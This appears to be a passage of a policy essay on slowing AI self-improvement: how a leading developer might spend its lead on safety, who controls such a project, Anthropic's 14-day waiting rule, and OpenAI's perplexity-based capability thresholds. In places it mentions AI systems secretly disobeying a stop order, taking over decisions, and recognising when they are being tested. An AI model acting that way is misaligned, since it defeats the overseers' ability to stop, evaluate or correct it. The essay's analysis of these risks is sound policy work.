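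A state with a bad government may eventually lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them or copy a better system. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would have no neighbours, and that surveillance might allow it to last indefinitely. He still sees a case for a good singleton, which could prevent arms races that independent states can't stop. Carlsmith supports efforts to restrain AI, but one of his main worries is that they could concentrate power, especially if one country or coalition enforces the restraint through AI-powered military dominance. His warning includes democracies.

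### Spending a lead on safety

A leader could also use its advantage without coercing anyone, by pausing work on more capable models while it made its existing ones safe. This might be necessary because, as Bostrom explains in his paper on openness, some safety work may be possible only after developers have built most of the system. If that work took six months, a team with close competitors would lose its lead by doing it. The more competitors there were, the more likely at least one would skip the work.

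A long lead would also let a developer choose a safer but less efficient system. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A company with close rivals would fall behind if it used the slower system, but a company with a large enough lead could use it until its researchers found a better method.

Either way, the company would have to finish before a follower caught up. Carlsmith assumes that better training methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given capability about every eight months, which is close to the rate in MIRI's draft treaty. At that rate, if the leader stopped improving, a rival with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years. The table extends his calculation and adds a case in which automated research has doubled the rate of progress.

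| Rival's computing power, compared with the leader's | Time to catch up at the estimated rate | Time to catch up at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 4 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 8 months |
| A tenth | 27 months | 13 months |
| A hundredth | 53 months | 27 months |

The calculation assumes that the rival already knows the leader's methods and that neither side gets more chips. If the leader's only advantage were better methods, a rival with just as many chips could eliminate it with a single theft. A lead in computing power lasts longer because a rival can't steal chips over a network.

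Automation could help the leader if it also sped up safety research. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and needs six months of safety work. If AI systems make that work twice as fast, the company can finish in three months and still be ahead. But if the rival's progress also doubles in speed, the lead lasts only two months, and the rival catches up before the safety work is done. So automation lets the leader do more safety work within its lead only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the rival. This is hard to count on, because automated tests can check whether training code runs faster but can't yet reliably check whether a model is safe.

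Several companies might also race to gain a lead that they could later use for safety work. Carlsmith warns that none of them might end up with much of a lead, and that the race itself could concentrate power.

A company that only wanted to pause could be more open than one that planned to stop its rivals. It could publish its goals and many of its safety methods, and let outside evaluators confirm that it had paused. Bostrom thinks this kind of openness is probably beneficial. The company would still have to protect its weights and its methods for making models more capable, and some safety research might reveal those methods.

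A project that used its lead to pause might still turn to coercion when the lead ran out. If its safety work was unfinished when a rival was about to catch up, it would have to resume development, let the rival overtake it, or try to stop the rival. A company that had promised never to coerce anyone would be under the most pressure to break that promise at this point.

### Who would control the project?

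Control could change hands several times before a project was able to stop anyone.

| Step | Who decides at first | Who could take over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automating research | The company's executives | The board or a regulator |
| Protecting the lead | Executives and security staff | A government that takes over the project |
| Gaining a decisive advantage | Whoever can give the best system instructions | A rogue employee, an army or the system itself |
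| Stopping rivals | The same people, if the system obeys | The system itself |
| Pausing for safety work | Executives, or the government in charge | Competitors, by catching up |

A government would probably step in before a private company became powerful enough to defy it. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* claims that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. A president who believed that would have little reason to let a private company keep control of such a system. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, some supporters of a race already recommend a large national project to give the United States such an advantage.

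A government takeover would transfer the decision from executives to politicians, who in a democracy answer to voters. It would also put the most capable AI under the same command as an army. Voters might learn about the project only after it had succeeded, and people in other countries would have no vote.

Grace observed that even if the United States could have dominated the world with atomic bombs, a small group within the project would have struggled to do so. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and using the bombs required aircraft, crews and military orders. An automated project might need far fewer people. pimpale asks whether a rogue employee who controlled a superintelligence for only a few hours could gain a decisive advantage. If so, who had access to the system at the time would matter more than the formal chain of command.

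A government that took over a project whose system was secretly disobedient would have the same problem as the company. Either might think it was in control until it ordered the system to stop and the system did not comply.

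## Can self-improvement be slowed by waiting periods and capability limits?

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a way to keep automated research from getting too far ahead of safety work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei would slow self-improvement by making developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. OpenAI would limit how far self-improvement can go by having developers agree on capability levels that nobody may pass without adequate safeguards.

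### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work, Tech Trenches reports. The rule restricts only the new model, so older models and human researchers can continue any kind of research. The rule presumably doesn't cover a new model that is cheaper but no more capable than existing ones.

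According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps design its successor.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the rule and Anthropic's other voluntary measures, including the pretraining delay, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore drop the rule without breaking a promise. It may also extend the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. California could sue over a violation if Anthropic added the rule to the safety framework that the state requires it to publish and follow, but probably not while the rule is only an experiment announced in an essay.

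### The proposed legal wait

Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to observe a longer waiting period and to undergo risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluation. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Safety work would again be exempt.

The wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", according to a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Amodei wants to target full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved. He would not ban all use of AI in AI research, because companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data.

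Congress would have to define which existing model a new model must surpass to trigger the waiting period. If it were the company's own previous model, every frontier company would have to wait. If it were the best model anywhere, only the leader would have to wait, and a 60-day wait could erase up to two thirds of a 90-day lead.

A company could also exploit the word "significantly" by making ten improvements that are each too small to trigger a waiting period. Or it could use a half-trained model for research before training officially ended, so a law would have to cover unfinished models that already outperform the previous one.

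### How much a wait slows development

Suppose a developer normally takes 120 days to get from one model to the next. If all progress stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days. In practice, people and older models would keep working on the successor. If they maintain a share *q* of the pace that the new model would make possible, a wait of *W* days lengthens the cycle to

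120 + *W* × (1 − *q*) days.

| Wait | All progress waits | Work continues at half the pace | Work continues at 80% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days (+12%) | 127 days (+6%) | 123 days (+2%) |
| 60 days | 180 days (+50%) | 150 days (+25%) | 132 days (+10%) |
| 90 days | 210 days (+75%) | 165 days (+38%) | 138 days (+15%) |

The last column is probably the most realistic as long as each model is only a little better than the one before. If new models became much more useful for research than their predecessors, *q* would fall and the wait would slow development more.

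A fixed wait also lengthens a short development cycle proportionally more than a long one. If automated research cut the cycle to 30 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by up to 47%, and a 60-day wait could triple it. Waiting periods therefore slow ordinary development modestly but could greatly slow the runaway acceleration that Amodei fears.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has used his group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of waiting periods. If a leading developer kept to a 14-day wait throughout the acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small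 improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

The same model puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day rule got less attention than the pretraining delay, but it could slow dangerous capabilities more if Anthropic keeps it. Lifland recommends a wait longer than 90 days, and his group had earlier suggested nine months as an example.

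### OpenAI's thresholds

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed two principles for shared standards. The first would limit how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would limit even a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control one far beyond their understanding.

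To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models, which has become harder as models have become more capable. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed as a common metric on 22 November.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For *n* tokens,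 the formula is

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity on parts of OpenAI's internal code that the company kept out of training. The table uses his figures as reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The second column assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in this field.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
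|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, as a forecast |

The step from 0.76 to the forecast window is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, or slightly smaller. Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. This is the best argument for using perplexity, because a general measure might help detect abilities that nobody has thought to test, whereas a hacking test can detect only hacking. Perplexity also works regardless of how much of the research AI systems did.

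Pachocki wants an industry standard to set a first limit and specify what developers must achieve before they go beyond it. One example of such a requirement is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which might speed up progress more than it speeds up safety work, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

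### Problems with perplexity

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of a perplexity limit. Developers use different training and evaluation data, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to performance on particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach. Written reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay below a perplexity limit while automated research improved its RL training, its tools and the way its models reason.

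Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which affects log-perplexity because it is averaged per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each assigning it a total log-probability of −100. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.56, so only the second would have crossed a limit of 0.7. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are.

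This problem is fairly easy to solve by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI can't give competitors its private code, and if everyone used a public collection, models might be trained on it and predict it well without being more capable. A company that wanted to stay under the limit could leave similar text out of its training data. An independent body with a secret collection could prevent some of this, if companies let it test their models.

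Even a fair comparison wouldn't show what a model will do. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that perplexity doesn't closely track risk, autonomy or tool misuse. He proposes testing instead whether models complete tasks and stay within their permissions in isolated environments. But Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make those results less reliable too. A regulator would be safer using both kinds of measure and acting if either reached its limit.

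### Measuring the rate of self-improvement

A fixed waiting period has the practical advantage that nobody has to measure how fast a company is improving itself. But an agency that wanted to extend the wait would need evidence that development was accelerating, and each available measure covers only part of that acceleration.

Anthropic's automation index relies on the company's own ratings, and METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks. Tech Trenches, written by a daily user of Anthropic's coding products, says the products often got worse during the same period. He accepts that both observations can be true, because his own programming work is much less well specified than a benchmark.

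Tracking the perplexity of a company's models over time would also measure progress in pretraining. But a fall in log-perplexity from 0.80 to 0.76 could come from more chips, better data or a new method, which either a person or an AI system might have devised. To isolate the effect of methods, a regulator could ask the company to train two small models with the same computing power and data, one using current methods and one using last year's. The difference in perplexity would show how much the methods had improved. An evaluator would still need research records to estimate how much AI contributed to that improvement.

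### Telling safety research from capability research

An evaluator with access to computing records could tell fairly easily whether anyone used a restricted model during its waiting period, but would find it much harder to tell whether a permitted job was safety research. For example, suppose a new model finds that its successor could cheat on some RL tasks, and it fixes those tasks. The fix makes the successor more honest, but it also makes the training more effective, because the successor now earns rewards only for solving the tasks.

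Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies for the exemption. Amodei thinks an evaluator could judge borderline cases, but Tech Trenches objects that he doesn't say whether anyone checks compliance with the 14-day rule or publishes a log of which jobs used the model. METR's embedded staff could probably do this if Anthropic asked them to. Congress could also narrow the exemption by requiring companies to publish safety work done during the wait, much as the AI Futures Project proposes for computing power reserved for safety.

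OpenAI's thresholds avoid part of this problem because they depend on the finished model rather than the purpose of the research behind it. But the problem arises again when someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Zvi doubts that mandatory risk reports would be hard to game, and says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another that it takes more seriously.

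### Who sets the limits, and who obeys them?

Under Amodei's outline, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, though he gives no values for them. The government could block a model that exceeded a threshold without matching safeguards. OpenAI wants common standards and accepts that interpreting them will require judgement. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's statement sets no numerical threshold or timeline and names no body to enforce the standards. If companies set the limits together, they would also face the antitrust problem that affects any agreement to slow down.

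A developer that ignored either voluntary scheme would face no legal penalty. A law could change that, but Amodei's speed limit has no bill text or sponsor yet. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was promoting a weaker draft bill in Congress. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company's use of its newest model for research during a waiting period would rarely meet that test.

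A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese rival that works at the same speed. If a 60-day wait delayed the American company by the full 60 days for each model, its lead would be gone after three models. If its work continued at 80% of the normal pace during the wait, it would lose only 12 days each time, and the lead would last for 15 models. Amodei would combine the limits with export controls on chips and restrictions on Chinese access to data centres abroad, which might also slow the rival.

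### Critics who want no limits, and critics who want a pause

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears the regulator more than the models. He argues that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off, and that established companies would write rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, according to Freedom Bunker. His objection applies more to thresholds than to a fixed wait, because a fixed wait leaves officials little to decide. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a smaller company approaching the frontier would face the same costs as the established ones with less money to cover them.

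Mark Zuckerberg told AI companies to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. President Trump dismissed Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump's adviser David Sacks said that if Amodei really believes AI could end humanity, he shouldn't be running Anthropic. Sacks's objection may be a fair challenge to Amodei's choices, but it doesn't show that the danger is small or that a waiting period would fail.

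Senator Sanders and others who want to ban superintelligence, as MIRI's treaty would, disagree more fundamentally with both companies, which would let development continue under conditions. Lifland doesn't ask for a permanent ban, but he wants a pause in AI R&D as soon as possible. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that Amodei relies too heavily on a domestic slowdown. In his view, a pause would show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. If China still raced ahead, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.
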